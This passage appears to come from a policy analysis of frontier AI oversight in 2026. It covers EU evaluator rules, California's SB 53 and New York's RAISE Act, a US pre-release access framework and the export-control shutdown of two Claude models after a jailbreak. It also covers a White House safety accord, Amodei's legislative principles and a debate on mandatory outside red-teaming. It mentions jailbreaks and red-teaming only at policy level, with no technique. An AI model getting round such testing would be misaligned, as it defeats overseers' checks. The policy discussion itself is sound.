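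Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the subject and experience of testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. None of these conditions covers money or personal ties, so whether evaluators with such ties qualify may depend largely on how strictly the AI Office interprets the word "independent". The code also requires that evaluators have adequate access, information, time and resources. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks, far longer than Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra.

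The developer then writes a report for the AI Office, ordinarily by the day of release. The report must include any external evaluators' reports that the developer can share, or explain why there were none. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and promises not to go ahead if it isn't. The release doesn't need the AI Office's approval. If the Commission later finds a serious problem, it can test the model itself, demand changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market.

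After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The same exception applies for comparably safe models.

### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and applies safeguards, how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before deploying a model, and how it uses third parties to check them. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much third-party evaluators were involved. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

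The law does not separately require red-teaming. A developer whose framework explains that it rarely uses outside testers could release a model with a report stating that no outsiders took part, and still comply.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but waiting to regulate leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows the state to check their claims. The approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

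SB 53 makes a scaling policy partly enforceable. If the law had applied in 2023 and Anthropic had published its first policy as its framework, Anthropic would have broken California law by deploying an ASL-3 model that had failed red-teaming. But Anthropic's current policy does not require a model to achieve any particular red-team result, so California has no such promise to enforce. A developer can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the law enforces only what companies promise, it gives them a reason to promise less, although Anthropic gave other reasons for rewriting its policy.

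New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and is setting up an office to oversee developers. The law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so a company releasing a model in December 2026 has no duties under it.

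### Washington's voluntary framework

In May 2026, the US federal government reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before public release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). These were renegotiated versions of agreements from Joe Biden's presidency. The same month, President Trump pulled a broader executive order hours before a signing ceremony because of concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to an analysis in Just Security.

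Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Its main provision, as Reddy describes it in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The agencies were then to design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify. If it was, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. Officials would use that time to identify and address cyber threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*.

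The order disclaims any power to block a release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that under Section 3(c) nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Another writer in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order alone, because that would need an existing or new statute.

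Ten days later, on June 12, the administration used a different power when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off access to both. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the trigger was a jailbreak and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about it. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

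This is the clearest case so far of a jailbreak taking a leading model off the market. But the government had published no standard for how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify removal, so other developers could learn little about what would put their own models at risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary. The decision followed no formal test, came after customers had started using the model, and affected a company already on bad terms with the administration, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive.

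The legal basis was also doubtful. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. A Harvard Law Review blog essay considers whether offering access to a model counts as a transfer if the model hasn't yet produced the outputs in question. The Commerce Department has held that potential access alone does not count as a transfer. The department might instead have listed model weights as a controlled item, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created that category.

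### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of a shutdown makes the "voluntary" framework compulsory in practice, whatever Section 3(c) provides. In this view, a developer that has seen the government shut down a rival's flagship model will find it hard to refuse a request for early access or a suggestion that it start with a smaller release.

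The argument is convincing about the pressure, but "licensing" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. Someone who applies for a licence usually knows who needs one, what the test is, when to expect a decision and how to appeal. AI developers have no public assurance of any of this. The evidence also comes largely from two episodes in one summer. It shows that the government can delay a release, but not that every powerful model needs its approval.

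The order's main features, which are the 30 days, the emphasis on cybersecurity and the existence of a benchmark, are public, but the benchmark's contents are classified. The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, Semafor reports, and briefed AI companies on it a few days later. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the administration then declined to publish it. Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join.

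In October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing a model with other governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does restrict sharing, an outside tester such as UK AISI could lose access for a reason the developer isn't free to explain. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

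The uncertainty has bothered companies too. By late June, some in an industry that had counted on Trump's hands-off approach wanted Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### What the White House accord pledges

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of protection:

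1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

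The external evaluator assesses the company's controls, which could mean attacking the model for weeks or interviewing staff and reading their records. The pledge also isn't tied to a release, so a company could launch a model before bringing in the evaluator. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

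The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no regulatory requirements, though its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an external evaluator might be sued under other laws for deceiving customers or investors. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei stressed after signing that the accord was only "a start", while the president's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

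The accord still goes further than the 2023 commitments. It calls for outside scrutiny of how a company controls its models during training, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. It also makes a board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed, so a critical report would give directors written warning.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

Anthropic has moved from supporting transparency laws to asking for much stronger ones. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures such as transparency legislation were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the company's proposal that month. Two days later, the government blocked Anthropic's models without the kind of rules the company wanted.

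In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Three of them concern testing and outside scrutiny:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
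- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.

The other two principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances. After the events of June, Anthropic has good reason to want a clear process for decisions to block a model. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that these decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process", to avoid arbitrary and secretive judgements.

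Amodei's proposal would impose all four duties at once, before training as well as before release. Parekh (2026) observes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the powers over testing and pacing together come close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. This makes the proposal harder to dismiss as a deal in which industry accepts light rules in exchange for immunity.

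The main weakness in METR's position at Anthropic is that the company can end the arrangement. The rule on embedded evaluators would fix this, but it would not by itself determine who chooses the evaluators or who pays them.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs quoted by Stanton, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

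### Should the law require outside red-teaming?

The best reason for a legal condition is that it would apply to every developer, which would ease the collective action problem behind Anthropic's rewrite. No developer would lose customers by waiting for an outside test if all of them had to pass one. Amodei says that even if most companies operate safely, one company that doesn't is enough to put the public at risk.

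Supporters also point to other industries. The Future of Life Institute compares evaluation before release with the way governments manage risk in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Just Security reports that Kevin Hassett, then the president's chief economic adviser, raised the idea of testing AI models "just like an FDA drug". The comparison supports having someone other than the manufacturer check the product. It is less useful for designing the test, because drug trials don't have to account for an adversary looking for a way around them.

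Critics doubt that there are enough good testers, and the EU's code has an exception for developers that can't find any. But the number of people needed may be manageable. If six developers each released five significant models a year, and a team of six spent 20 working days on each model, the testing would take 3,600 person-days a year, or about 16 people working full time. Separate teams for four kinds of risk would bring this to 64. It would be harder to find 64 people with the right skills before AI companies hired them. A law could create steady demand for such people, but if it took effect before there were enough of them, developers would get official certificates based on weak tests.

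Many test questions have to stay secret, including some about weapons that are rightly classified. A government can keep them confidential and still publish which models need testing, how long testing may take, who decides and what a developer can do about a refusal. Publishing these rules would address critics' fear that secrecy would make the whole system impossible to check. The US government has withheld the framework as well as the benchmark, and has given the public no way to judge whether that was necessary.

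A mandatory wait costs developers money and keeps useful products from the public. It can also reduce safety, for example by keeping an older model with weaker safeguards on sale while testers examine its replacement. The EU's exception for models that are at least as safe addresses much of this problem. The worry that delay would help China catch up is harder to answer. Amodei would combine regulation with strict controls on chip exports, remote access to data centres and theft of model weights. Those controls might preserve an American lead long enough to allow careful testing, though whether they would work is disputed. A month's wait per release is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing the whole industry.

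A government that can block a model can use that power against a company it dislikes. The danger is greater because no legislature can write a simple pass mark. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, so a law that allowed no successful jailbreaks would ban every model. If the law required only testing, it would block none. Officials would therefore have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and they could use that judgement to hide other motives. China already requires public chatbots to go through a security assessment and registration before launch, and its standards largely concern prohibited content, including political content.

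The events of June 2026 weaken this objection but do not remove it. The United States had no licensing law, yet the government shut down two models under a law meant for something else. A licensing statute could at least require published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to a court. The Supreme Court set a precedent in 1965, when it allowed states to license films only if the censor decided quickly, bore the burden of proof and faced prompt review by a judge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. These protections would work only if Congress also stopped officials from using export controls to bypass the new process.

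Rules can unintentionally favour some companies over others. A rich developer can afford to wait a month for a test, but a start-up might run out of money. California avoids this problem by exempting smaller companies from its main duties, but this would let a small company release a very dangerous model with little scrutiny. It makes more sense to base testing requirements on what a model can do and to subsidise the cost for small firms. A company's commercial partners can also become involved. In the June episode, Amazon, which develops its own models, supplied the report that led to Anthropic's shutdown. A fair system would need someone without a commercial interest to confirm such a report before anyone acted on it.

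Open-weight models from abroad are the hardest case. A government can bar a domestic company from publishing its weights, but it can't stop people from downloading similar weights that a foreign developer has already posted. Restricting which models domestic businesses use would protect their customers but wouldn't stop an attacker. A testing law would therefore do the most good for capabilities that only a few developers have, in the months before others develop them.
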